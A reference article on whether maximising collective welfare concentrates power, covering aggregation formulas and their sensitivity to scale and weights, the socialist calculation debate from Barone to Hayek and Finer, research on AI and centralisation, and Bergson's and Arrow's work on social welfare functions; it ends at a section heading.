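# Whether maximising collective welfare re-creates central control, and who defines welfare

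## What a welfare-maximising rule is, and what centralisation means here

A welfare-maximising rule is an instruction to choose the available option that leaves a group of people best off as a whole. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, and economists, market designers and engineers have since turned it into formulas that a ministry or a computer can apply. Some people think such a rule disperses power, because anyone can follow it without taking orders, while others think it concentrates power, because somebody first has to decide what "best off" means, whose welfare counts and how much.

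Suppose a thousand people each have an AI agent that buys, books and negotiates on their behalf with little supervision. Every agent has the same instruction, which is to maximise the total welfare of the thousand people. No central body approves the agents' decisions, and each agent acts on what it knows of its own situation. It is not obvious whether this arrangement spreads or concentrates power.

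Developers have already built the two halves of the imagined case separately. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave 69 employees one agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. The agents struck 186 deals, and no human stepped in once trading had begun. Each agent served one person. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instead gave ten agents a common goal, "Maximize the system's overall revenue", and left each to decide what to ask for, what to share and when to hand in its work. Revenue is a poor stand-in for welfare, but the structure is the same as in the imagined case, where many agents make their own decisions in pursuit of one objective that none of them wrote.

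### Utility, comparison and welfare functions

*Utility* here means a number for how well an outcome serves one person. People dispute what it should measure (pleasure, satisfied preferences, health, money), and governments have had to settle the question in practice. *Ordinal* utility shows only which outcome a person prefers, while *cardinal* utility also shows by how much, as a thermometer shows whether Tuesday's rise in temperature was twice Monday's. As with a thermometer, the zero and the size of the units are conventions. Multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten, or adding ten to each, does not change the preferences they describe.

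An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgement that one person is better off than another, or gains more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of level (Ann is better off under this plan than Ben is) from comparisons of units (Ann gains three times what Ben loses). It also describes statements about whether someone's welfare is above or below zero. A *planner*, meaning whoever maximises welfare on the group's behalf, has to decide which of these statements to treat as meaningful, and Ann's and Ben's preferences don't settle that question.

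A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so identifying one doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's. But this test can't settle whether a change is good if anybody loses. For those cases, a planner needs a *welfare function*, a formula that turns everyone's utilities or rankings into one ranking of outcomes for the group. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem showed in 1951 that rankings alone are a very limited basis for such a formula. A welfare function becomes an *aggregate objective* when somebody gives it to a government, a market or a machine to maximise.

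### The sum, the product and the minimum

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) compares three formulas that engineers use in systems that share out water, road space or electricity. Each formula combines the utilities of n people, u₁ to uₙ, into a measure of the group's welfare, W. The system then picks the outcome with the highest W.

- The sum, or utilitarian rule: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
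- The product, or Nash rule, after the mathematician John Nash: W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
- The minimum, or maximin rule, after the philosopher John Rawls: W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Suppose three people face three possible outcomes. X gives them utilities of 10, 10 and 1, Y gives them 9, 6 and 4, and Z gives them 5 each. Every move from one outcome to another hurts somebody, so the Pareto test cannot rank them. The formulas can, but they produce different rankings.

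| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21 | 19 | 15 | X |
| Product | 100 | 216 | 125 | Y |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 5 | Z |
| Sum, third person's scale × 10 | 30 | 55 | 60 | Z |
| Product, third person's scale × 10 | 1,000 | 2,160 | 1,250 | Y |
| Minimum, third person's scale × 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | X |

The lower half of the table repeats the exercise with the third person's utilities multiplied by ten, although her preferences and her life are unchanged. Maximising the sum now selects Z, the best outcome for her, instead of X, the worst. Maximising the minimum shifts the choice in the opposite direction. Maximising the product still selects Y, because the factor of ten multiplies all three products equally and leaves their order unchanged.

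*FairFRESH* (2026), a paper on a system that recommends food to households, gives the general proof and finds the same pattern in small cases. In one of them, two household members get one food each. The first member values the two foods at 0.1 and 0.3, and the second values them at 0.2 and 0.5. Maximising the sum gives the first member the food she likes less, but doubling her numbers gets her the other one. In a different case with three foods, halving the first member's numbers gets her a better bundle under the minimum rule. A larger scale therefore helps a person under the sum and hurts her under the minimum, which matters a good deal if people report their own utilities.

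The product has its own weakness, because it depends on where the zero lies on each person's utility scale. If we add ten to the third person's original utilities, which is just as harmless a change of description, the products become 1,100, 756 and 375, and the choice moves from Y to X. The same change would not affect the choice under the sum, because every total rises by ten. To address this, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, ask the designer to name a benchmark outcome, such as no service at all, and to multiply people's gains over that benchmark. The choice then no longer depends on the scale, but somebody has to pick the benchmark.

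The result also depends on the *weights*, the numbers that fix how much each person's utility counts in the total. If the third person counts once, on her original scale, X has the highest sum. If she counts three times, Y does, and if she counts six times, Z does. If she is left out of the group altogether, all three formulas select X. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), which studies an AI agent acting for several people at once, treats it as an advantage that the sum can express any set of weights, including priority for one person. This flexibility also means that someone must supply the weights before the sum can be maximised.

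In this example, whoever sets the formula and the scale determines the outcome before anyone acts, but the example is designed to make the formulas disagree. Whoever sets the formula has the most influence when interests conflict, and little when one option is better for everybody than all the others, because the sum, the product and the minimum all rank that option first.

The facts of a case can partly determine which formula to use. Hall and colleagues identify the comparisons each rule needs. The sum requires a common scale for one person's gain and another's loss. The minimum requires only a judgement about who is worse off. The product requires no comparison between people, given the benchmark. A designer who cannot defend a common scale should not use the sum, and Shilov and colleagues think designers often assume such a scale without noticing. They cite ride-hailing, where the assumption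 can leave people in remote areas with disproportionately long waits.

This advice rules out some formulas but still leaves a choice. Hall and colleagues consider a power grid where households produce more solar electricity than the lines can carry, so the operator has to curtail some of it. In their simplest version, the sum formula minimises the total electricity lost, and the minimum formula minimises the largest single cut. The product formula multiplies together the amounts accepted from each household and maximises the result. It never shuts anyone off completely, because a single zero would make the whole product zero. Some laws call for as much renewable generation as possible, while grid regulation calls for non-discriminatory access, and these demands point to different formulas. Hall and colleagues write that engineers end up "making decisive assumptions regarding what society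 wants", and they recommend that designers state the formula, the comparisons behind it and the weights as part of the specification.

### Four kinds of control

Much of the argument over welfare rules comes from using "centralised" to mean different things. This reference uses a working division into four kinds of control. *Control over actions* is the power to decide what each member of the group does. *Control over information* means holding in one place the facts needed to choose well. *Control over the objective* is the power to say what counts as welfare, whose welfare counts and with what weights. *Control over amendment* is the power to change the objective later, or to stop others from changing it. The four often go together, but a group can centralise some without the others.

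The grid operator controls actions but not the objective. It decides from moment to moment whose panels to curtail, while laws, regulations and policies set the criteria. The separation is incomplete, because the engineers who write the operator's software fill gaps in the law.

*Project Deal* centralised information but not actions. Before trading began, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed all the participants about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. One company therefore held everyone's preferences, but a separate agent made deals for each person. This did not make the participants equal. In parallel runs, Anthropic assigned some people a weaker model. Across the runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice the disadvantage.

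The experiment by Yadav and colleagues is close to a pure case of control over the objective without control over actions. The experimenters gave ten agents the same goal and scattered a hundred pieces of information among them. The agents needed one another's pieces to finish tasks and could share them without penalty. Agents following a simple cooperative script finished about 204 tasks. Ten copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 79% as many, and ten copies of OpenAI's o3 finished 17%. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so its agents could do the work and had mostly failed to pass information on. The models are from 2025 and the percentages will have dated, but the experiment still shows that writing an objective for agents does not give control over what they do with it.

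Someone who writes a set of rules can also lose control over how they change. Ludwig Zamenhof created all of Esperanto's original rules, but it now evolves through use like any living language, with no authority in charge. This example comes from *The Meaning of Decentralization* (2017), an essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, also available as FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. It applies here only to how rules are written and changed, because a language has no welfare function.

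Buterin divides the subject differently. *Architectural* decentralisation concerns how many physical computers make up a system and how many can fail before it does. *Political* decentralisation concerns how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. *Logical* decentralisation concerns whether the system looks like a single object or a swarm, and his rough test is whether both halves would keep working if someone cut it in two. He considers blockchains architecturally and politically decentralised but logically centralised, since all participants share one agreed state. A thousand agents with one aggregate objective are similar, because they run on many machines, perhaps with many owners, but share a single goal. His political category does not distinguish between running a system, writing its goal and being able to change that goal, and the dispute about welfare rules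 is about those differences. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, published by the venture-capital firm a16z, replied that only the political sense is useful, because computer science already has better words for the others. That objection is weaker against the fourfold division, since control over actions, the objective and its amendment is plainly a matter of power. Information is the doubtful case, because knowing everybody's wishes gives a planner power only if the planner can act on them.

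### Two short answers

One view is that a welfare rule disperses power. A ruler gives orders, has favourites and can change his mind overnight, whereas a published formula with equal weights favours nobody by name. If two people's utilities are swapped, the group's ranking stays the same, a property that Hall and colleagues call anonymity. The inputs come from the people affected, so the answer changes when what they want changes. Buterin's remarks on law offer a comparison. In a civil-law country one legislature writes the code and many courts apply it with wide discretion, and nobody would describe the legislature as deciding each case. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* also supports dispersed decisions by repeating the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a planner in a capital city cannot possess the specific knowledge of time and place that individuals have. This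 is a strong argument against central control of actions and information, but it does not address who should write the objective.

The opposing view is that "a rule needs an author". *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a paper that searches automatically for rules to govern groups of AI agents, draws on the older economics for the point that any specific welfare formula requires value judgements. The X, Y, Z example requires at least five, about the formula, the scale, the zero point, the weights and who belongs to the group. Anonymity constrains only the weights. Everyone counts equally throughout the table, yet changing the scale still changes which option has the highest sum, from X to Z.

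The formal tests for dictatorship do not detect this kind of influence either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "imposed" rule, which ranks the outcomes in a fixed order whatever anybody prefers. It passes the standard non-dictatorship test because no member of the group automatically gets their way. The person who fixed the order does not appear in the mathematics. An imposed rule is an extreme case, and it fails the requirement to respect unanimous preferences, which the sum, the product and the minimum all meet.

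The more faithfully agents follow an objective, the more it matters who writes it. If each of the thousand agents follows its objective faithfully, an error in the objective affects all of them. Buterin warns of a similar problem in blockchains, where many computers running the same software share the same bug. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put language-model agents into a game in which players can pay into a common pot to avert a shared loss. Telling agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions they made when there was no risk to avert.

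Someone who holds that a rule is not a ruler can accept nearly all of this, since every statute has a drafter, and drafting a statute does not make someone a ruler. An objective that only its author can rewrite is harder to reconcile with that view. The thousand agents are then in much the same position as a ministry's staff, who also decide a great deal for themselves until the minister changes the policy.

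## Planning by rule: the dispute of 1908 to 1945

In the socialist calculation debate, which ran from 1908 to 1945, economists argued about whether a state that owned the land and the factories could use them as well as competing firms do. They first argued about whether a planner could work out the best plan, and by the end they were also arguing about who decides which plan counts as best.

### Barone's ministry

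The Italian economist Enrico Barone set up the problem in his 1908 essay "The Ministry of Production in the Collectivist State", which appears in English in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), by Pierson, Mises and colleagues. His imaginary ministry runs production and must achieve the "maximum collective welfare", a phrase Barone called very vague. There is no money, but the ministry publishes exchange ratios between goods, measured in a standard kind of work, and people spend their earnings as they like. Each person also receives a share γ of X, the income from the state's property, and all the shares add up to one.

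He then gave the vague phrase a definite meaning. For any small change in production, the ministry values what each person gains or loses at the current exchange ratios and adds up the results. It makes the change if the total is positive, and stops when no change would have a positive total. Suppose Ann gains 3 and Ben gains 2 from a change, but Carla loses 6. The total is minus 1, so the ministry rejects the change. Even if Ann and Ben gave Carla everything they had gained, she would still be 1 short.

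To meet this test, the ministry must produce everything at the lowest possible cost, and each product's exchange ratio must equal its cost. Free competition leads to the same conditions, so a ministry that starts with the same resources as a competitive market produces the same quantities. Barone also found as many equations as unknowns and concluded that the problem has a definite answer, though an equal count does not guarantee a solution.

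Barone's total adds up values at exchange ratios, not utilities, so nobody has to compare Ann's satisfaction with Carla's. But people with more to spend have more influence over what the ministry makes, and how much they have to spend depends partly on γ. Barone took γ as given. He wrote that the community sets it "on certain ethical and social criteria", which he declined to discuss directly. He advised that a ministry wanting to help one group should change the shares and leave production alone, because distorting production harms the losers more than a direct transfer would. In terms of the four kinds of control, the ministry directs production, consumers direct their own spending and the community holds the objective, though Barone didn't explain how the community would agree on it.

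### Prices without owners

Barone's equations describe the correct exchange ratios but do not explain how a working ministry would find them. Hoff (1949), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Society*, gives the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises most of the credit for drawing attention to this question. Mises argued in 1920 that economic calculation requires money prices. According to the Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, a socialist state can keep a market for bread and shoes, but if it owns all the machines and raw materials, nobody trades them, and no prices form to show how scarce they are.

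Friedrich Hayek, who edited the 1935 volume, gave an example in his introduction. One engineer proposes a process that leaves plenty of land but little labour for other uses, and another proposes the reverse. Without a common standard of value, a planner can't tell which process leaves more resources over. Mises treated the distribution of consumer goods as a separate matter, as Barone had. In FEE's edition of *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, he calls the question of who consumes what the "crux" of socialist distribution.

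Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied that prices could come from trial and error. In his scheme, consumers buy in an ordinary market, while a Central Planning Board announces prices for what the state owns. Managers treat those prices as fixed and follow rules instead of pursuing profit. The board then adjusts prices to balance supply and demand (Econlib, *Oskar Ryszard Lange*).

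Abba Lerner, who largely shared Lange's aims, gave the rules their best-known form. In *A Note on Socialist Economics*, Lerner (1936) told managers to produce at the lowest total cost and to expand output as long as the price covers the *marginal cost*, the cost of making one more unit. Lange had originally aimed at a price equal to the average cost. Suppose a mill costs 1,000 a week to keep open, plus 10 for each tonne it makes. At 50 tonnes a week the average cost is 30. If a buyer offers 20 for one more tonne, a manager following the average-cost rule refuses the sale, although the tonne costs only 10 to make. Lerner thought Lange had copied the outward features of a competitive market but missed the one that mattered. *Capitalism as socialism*, a later study of the debate, reports that Lange revised his argument in important respects for the 1938 book version, partly in response to Lerner.

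The board might, for example, start by announcing a price of 100 per tonne of steel. Each mill expands until its next tonne would cost more than 100, and together the mills make 300 tonnes. At that price the railways and machine builders order 500. The board sees that it is 200 tonnes short and raises the price to 130. The mills bring older, costlier furnaces into use and make 390 tonnes, while some customers switch to timber and total orders drop to 350. That leaves 40 tonnes unsold, so the board lowers the price to 125. The mills now make 375 tonnes and customers order the same amount, so the last tonne costs 125 to make, which is also what it is worth to the customer who buys it.

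The board found this price by observing only the shortage and then the surplus, without knowing any mill's costs or any customer's plans. The managers made their own decisions about furnaces and timber, and none of them had to think about collective welfare. In theory, therefore, a welfare rule can work through many separate decisions if managers obey the rules and the board can keep up with events.

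### Whose valuations?

The machine builders in the example order steel because they expect people to buy what their machines will make. Consumers' spending therefore steers the system, and Lerner wrote that his rules served "the tastes of the spenders of income". Lange gave his managers the same purpose but made an exception for saving. Lerner quoted him as accepting that consumers would no longer determine how fast society accumulates capital. Lange called this "the price the consumer has to pay" for living under socialism.

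This exception is large, because the rate of investment determines how much people give up now for the sake of people later. Whoever sets it chooses how much weight the future gets. Barone had left this decision to savers. His ministry would offer a premium to anyone who postponed consumption, see how much people saved, and adjust the premium until it could pay what it had promised. Lerner also thought that Lange had conceded too much. He suggested that citizens could vote on the rate, or that the state bank could use people's borrowing and lending as a guide. But the authorities would follow this guide only "if they wished", and he allowed that they might prefer some other criterion.

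The same difficulty arose with the *social dividend*, each citizen's share of the state's income, which Lange wanted to pay as a percentage of wages. Lerner used an example to show why this was a mistake. Suppose job A pays £2 a week and job B pays £3, matching what a worker produces in each, and the dividend doubles both wages. People will then move between the jobs until B is £2 a week more unpleasant than A, even though it produces only £1 more. Moving a man from B to A would reduce output by £1 but spare him £2 worth of unpleasantness. The dividend must therefore not depend on the wage, but Lerner wrote that the state may otherwise distribute it "on any basis whatever".

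The rules for managers thus leave somebody else to decide how much to invest and who gets the dividend. In Lerner's later system, as the economist James Meade described it, the state would make incomes more equal through a progressive income tax and an egalitarian dividend. That policy is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the rule that price should equal marginal cost.

### Hayek on knowledge

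Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that economists had fully worked out the mathematical conditions for the best use of resources, chiefly that the rate at which one good can replace another must be the same in every use. He objected that nobody has the information to put into the equations. It exists in fragments, such as a shipper's knowledge of which lorries will travel half empty next week or a merchant's knowledge of stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Some of it is also *tacit*, meaning that people act on it but cannot put it into words.

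Lange's scheme partly anticipates this objection, because the managers keep their local knowledge and the board watches only shortages and surpluses. But "steel" covers hundreds of grades, in different places and for delivery on different dates, and each combination needs a price. If a furnace cracks on a Tuesday, a private mill can raise its price that afternoon. A board has to wait until the shortage appears in its figures. Langbert, a later critic, adds that political and bureaucratic processes are too inflexible for trial and error to succeed. The board also can't easily tell whether a manager really chose the cheapest method, or only says so, without learning what the manager knows. (Economists later designed payments that make honest reports worthwhile.)

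Faster communication, better measurement and more computing power all weaken this objection, and it would apply less to a board that priced a few standard goods than to one that priced everything.

### Hayek on values

A year earlier, in *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) had made an objection that doesn't depend on speed or computing power. He argued in chapter 5 that the phrases planners use for their goal, such as "the general welfare", are too indefinite to determine what anyone should do. Anyone drawing up a single plan for the economy has to decide how much one person's need for a doctor counts against another's for a teacher, and so on for every use of every resource. Such a plan therefore presupposes a complete ranking of human values, and Hayek held that "no such complete ethical code exists". People who run their own lives have had no reason to develop one, because they don't need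 to agree on whether one person's piano lessons matter more than a neighbour's allotment.

He added that no mind could take in the needs of millions of people and give each a weight. This objection is close to the argument about knowledge. A sufficiently powerful computer might overcome that limit, but disagreement over the weights is a separate problem.

Hayek didn't think a parliament could choose an economic plan by majority vote. Suppose three parties of equal size want to plan the economy around farming, heavy industry and housing respectively. Each ranks its own plan first, having no plan second and the other two plans last. Every member wants planning, yet each plan would lose two to one against having no plan. Hayek compared such a country to a group who commit to a journey together before agreeing on where to go. In his account, parliament then hands the planning to experts, because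 only they know which needs conflict. He concluded that the experts will inevitably "impose their scale of preferences on the community".

A planning board with complete information and unlimited computing power could solve Barone's equations for any set of shares and any rate of investment, and list exactly who gains and who loses under each. It would have a best plan for every case but could not calculate which shares and rate to use. Asking everybody would help, but where the answers conflicted, somebody would still have to choose how to combine them.

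The objection is much stronger against a plan that fixes the output of every factory than against Lange's. Lange's consumers choose between boots and bread by spending their money, so his board needs agreement on far fewer matters, including income shares, investment and things that people do not buy individually, such as defence. Market economies have to settle these matters too, and their distribution of income depends on property and inheritance laws that people made. Hayek accepted that a democracy which acts only where people truly agree must leave some things to chance. This is a reason to limit the state, but leaving a matter to chance still produces winners and losers, and a majority may reasonably want to change the result.

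### Finer's reply and the welfare state

The political scientist Herman Finer published a book-length attack the following year, *Road to Reaction* (Finer, 1945). He argued that the real alternative to dictatorship was democracy, which he defined as "government fully responsible to the people", and that economic competition was no substitute for it. His main evidence was the Great Depression. At the lowest point, in 1933, almost 12 million Americans were out of work and national income was 51% below its 1929 level. Elected politicians then passed banking laws, social security and labour standards, each of which needed a majority but not a complete ethical code drawn up beforehand.

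Finer also accused Hayek of wanting to write competition into the constitution in a form no later majority could amend. This is an opponent's summary, but it raises the question of who can amend such a rule, because a rule that prevents officials from planning also prevents voters from asking them to plan.

Finer's examples show that a democracy can choose ends one at a time, but not that it can agree on a plan for the whole economy, which Hayek had denied. The British economist Evan Durbin narrowed the disagreement in 1945 by defining planning more modestly, as "a principle of administration and not an inflexible budget of production". Public corporations would make the decisions and answer to an elected parliament through a supreme economic authority. Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, thinks this misses Hayek's main concern. On his reading, Hayek valued democracy as a means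 of protecting people's freedom to pursue their own plans, so winning an election would not entitle a government to plan their lives for them.

Makovi describes a dispute over whether the later history of welfare states counts against Hayek. Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail argue that Hayek himself applied the book's arguments to the welfare state, and they conclude that he was wrong because welfare states haven't turned into Soviet or Nazi dictatorships. Bruce Caldwell answers that the book was about full command planning, and Peter Boettke and Nicholas Snow also insist on reading it in its historical setting. Farrant and McPhail reply that a book about an extinct form of socialism can't also be a guide to present policy. Makovi sides with Hayek, partly because he considers detailed regulation a light form of command planning.

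The text partly supports both sides. Most of chapter 5 concerns a single plan for the whole economy, as Caldwell maintains. But Hayek also wrote that once the state controls a large enough part of the economy, it indirectly controls almost everything, and he cited Germany in 1928, where public authorities controlled the use of 53% of national income. His claim in that passage does not depend on a central plan, which supports Farrant and McPhail.

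If Hayek was predicting that large welfare states would become dictatorships, the record is strong evidence against him. It is weaker evidence against his argument about values, because welfare states redistribute a lot of income in cash and let people choose how to spend it, much as Barone recommended, so they never needed a complete ranking of everyone's needs. But they do show that a society can decide part of an objective by voting, tolerate the remaining disagreement and revise the decision later.

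### What AI changes

Recent work on artificial intelligence has reopened Hayek's argument about knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain's head office and the managers of two of its branches. Each manager can put effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Her effort depends on her share of the eventual income, and that share depends on what she could earn without the others. They ask whether headquarters or the managers should own the cafés, since the owner has the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover.

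λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more productive effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much of the value of her effort a manager keeps if she works alone with her own café. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has at least as much reason to invest when it owns everything, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive overall. If α is 0.2, central ownership is more productive for any λ above 1.6.

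This first version leaves out Hayek's point. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add it by assuming that only the manager can hold the local knowledge and that a café is useless without it. When headquarters deals with one manager, owning the other café gives it no advantage, because somebody else has the knowledge needed to run that café. The gain from coordination therefore no longer affects incentives, so the managers should own the cafés. But if AI can turn the knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the original condition applies again.

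Processing capacity matters as well. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, central ownership is certain to be more productive when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.49 to favour the centre if headquarters can follow five cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can follow all ten. A machine that processes more information therefore helps the centre even if the information about each café is no better.

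The early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. These examples predate modern AI, and retail chains also grew for other reasons, so the evidence makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how far it will go.

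Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect significantly more centralisation, but they discuss several forces against it. AI systems can fail in rare situations for which they have little data, and some decisions have to be made before a message could reach headquarters. Laws may require a human on the spot. Headquarters can also send codified knowledge to the branches. Other writers expect AI agents to bargain on people's behalf and make planners less necessary.

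The model concerns control over actions and information. It takes the objective as given, because all the parties want a larger surplus and divide it by a fixed formula. That is reasonable for a chain of cafés, whose output has a market price. An economy-wide planner maximising the value of output would need prices to add it up. Those prices would depend on how much each person had to spend, which again raises the question of who sets γ.

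## Whose welfare function? Bergson, Samuelson and Arrow from 1938

Barone left it to the community to set each person's share of the state's income, but didn't explain how its members would agree on the shares. In 1938 the American economist Abram Bergson found a way to write such judgements into the mathematics without deciding who should make them. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether a group could derive such judgements from its members' own preferences, and proved that under certain conditions it can't. The argument over whether this refuted Bergson lasted more than fifty years, according to *The Death of Welfare Economics*, a history of the controversy. People still cite Arrow's theorem as proof that pursuing collective welfare requires a dictator.

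### An observer's values

Bergson's *social welfare function* assigns a number to every possible distribution of goods and work, with higher numbers for better distributions. Only the order of the numbers matters. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), where the function represents the values of an "ethical observer". He did not specify who this observer was or what she believed, writing that "any possible opinion is admissible".

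Both men usually added one restriction, that the observer must respect people's preferences about their own lives. If a change suits one person better and leaves everyone else as well off as before, welfare rises. The function can then be written as W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ), which looks like the formulas for the sum, the product and the minimum, but here each U only represents one person's ranking. An economist who multiplies Ann's numbers by ten must also rewrite W to divide them by ten, so every decision stays the same. In the earlier example of outcomes X, Y and Z, changing the third person's scale changed the outcome with the highest sum from X to Z. An observer who had settled on X would have adjusted the formula and kept X.

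Samuelson first published an example of such a function in 1977, and only as a sketch. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, worked out a related one in full. In theirs, the observer picks a reference bundle of goods and finds what fraction of it each person would like as much as her own share. The lowest fraction is the score for the whole distribution.

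Suppose there are ten loaves and ten bottles of wine. Ann would always swap two loaves for a bottle, and Ben would always swap two bottles for a loaf. If Ann gets all the wine and Ben all the bread, each likes their share as much as two-thirds of the entire stock. An even split would give each of them half, so the observer prefers to give Ann the wine and Ben the bread. Giving everything to either person would score zero, because the other would have nothing. Neither person's preferences always prevail, and the observer never has to ask whether Ann enjoys wine more than Ben enjoys bread.

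The observer does have to choose the reference bundle, and her choice can change the verdict even when Ann's and Ben's preferences stay the same. Suppose someone proposes moving three of Ann's ten bottles to Ben. Measured against the entire stock, the lowest fraction falls from 67% to 47%, so the observer rejects the proposal. Measured in loaves alone, the value of Ann's share to her falls from 20 loaves to 14, while the value of Ben's share to him rises from 10 to 11.5. The lowest value therefore rises from 10 to 11.5, and the observer approves.

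Bergson wrote in 1954 that he had no objection to comparing people, only to the claim that anyone could do so without ethical premises. But he and Samuelson never said which premises to use in his welfare function. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the function, but call it useless for making policy as it stood.

### Arrow's question

Arrow wanted a procedure that a group could adopt before anyone knew its members' preferences, and that would turn whatever those preferences proved to be into a ranking for the group. The obvious candidate is majority voting, but the Marquis de Condorcet had found a problem with it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example, with three voters and three options:

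- Voter 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Voter 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Voter 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each voter's own ranking is consistent. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result without casting a vote. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B.

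Instead of testing other voting methods one at a time, Arrow listed conditions that a good method should meet. In the form that economists have used since his 1963 edition, they are:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *Social ordering*: it always produces a complete ranking of the options, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
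- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. If nobody's preference between those two changes, the group's ranking of them doesn't change either.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preference for one option over another always carries over to the group ranking, whatever the others prefer.

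Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no procedure meets all five conditions. He described them as value judgements, so they can be disputed, as a welfare function can.

### How a decisive group shrinks to one person

A group is *decisive* if, whenever all its members strictly prefer one option to another, the collective ranking does too. Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

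Split the decisive group into two parts, Left and Right. Suppose everyone in Left ranks the options A, B, C, everyone in Right ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. This is Condorcet's example again, with groups in place of voters. Left and Right both prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, Left has won on that pair against everyone else, because only Left prefers A to C. If A is not above C, then B must be above A, because B is above C. Only Right prefers B to A, so Right has won on that pair against everyone else. Either way, one part wins on a pair against everyone else, and by independence it will win on that pair whenever people divide over it in the same way, whatever they think of the other options.

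If Left wins on one pair, it then wins on every pair. Suppose Left wins on A against C, and let D be any third option. Suppose also that everyone in Left ranks A above C and C above D, while everyone else ranks C above both A and D. The collective ranking puts A above C because Left wins on that pair, and C above D because everybody agrees, so it must put A above D. The others could rank A and D in either order, so by independence Left wins on that pair whatever their preferences. Similar steps cover every other pair, which makes Left decisive.

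The same argument applies to Left, and then to whichever part of Left survives. Halving the surviving group each time reduces a thousand people to one in ten splits.

### What the dictator can and cannot do

The person left at the end is Arrow's *dictator*, a term that describes how a procedure's output depends on its inputs, not who controls the procedure. She need not hold office, give orders or even know about her position. Suppose an engineer programs the thousand agents from the earlier example to copy the ranking of Ann, a nurse who has never heard of the scheme. Ann is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the engineer is not, despite having chosen her and being able to replace her with Ben tomorrow. A general who has seized power but lets the public overrule him on the colour of postboxes is not one either, because Arrow's dictator prevails on every pair of options.

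There is another reason the theorem does not show that collective welfare needs a dictator. Arrow showed that the other four conditions together imply a dictator, so a group can avoid having a dictator by giving up any of the four. Majority voting gives up social ordering, since it can produce cycles. But it never produces a cycle when an odd number of voters are choosing a tax rate and each likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite. A procedure designed for such cases gives up unrestricted domain and loses little by it.

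Independence is the condition that voting methods in use most often break. Under the *Borda count*, with three options, each voter gives two points to her favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. If the two voters then move C to the bottom, giving B, A, C, A gets 8 points and B still has 7. A now beats B, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B. If those two voters really prefer A to C, they can still make B win by falsely ranking C above A.

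Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies. He argued that the group's choice between the two survivors shouldn't depend on whether the candidate died before or after the ballot. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that he described the condition's consequences without showing that methods which break it are unreasonable. Voters' views of a third option may reveal something relevant about the other two, as the reference bundle did in the bread and wine case. By 1967 Arrow himself thought the condition "stricter than desirable", because preferences over unavailable options might make it possible to compare people.

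### Does society have a ranking?

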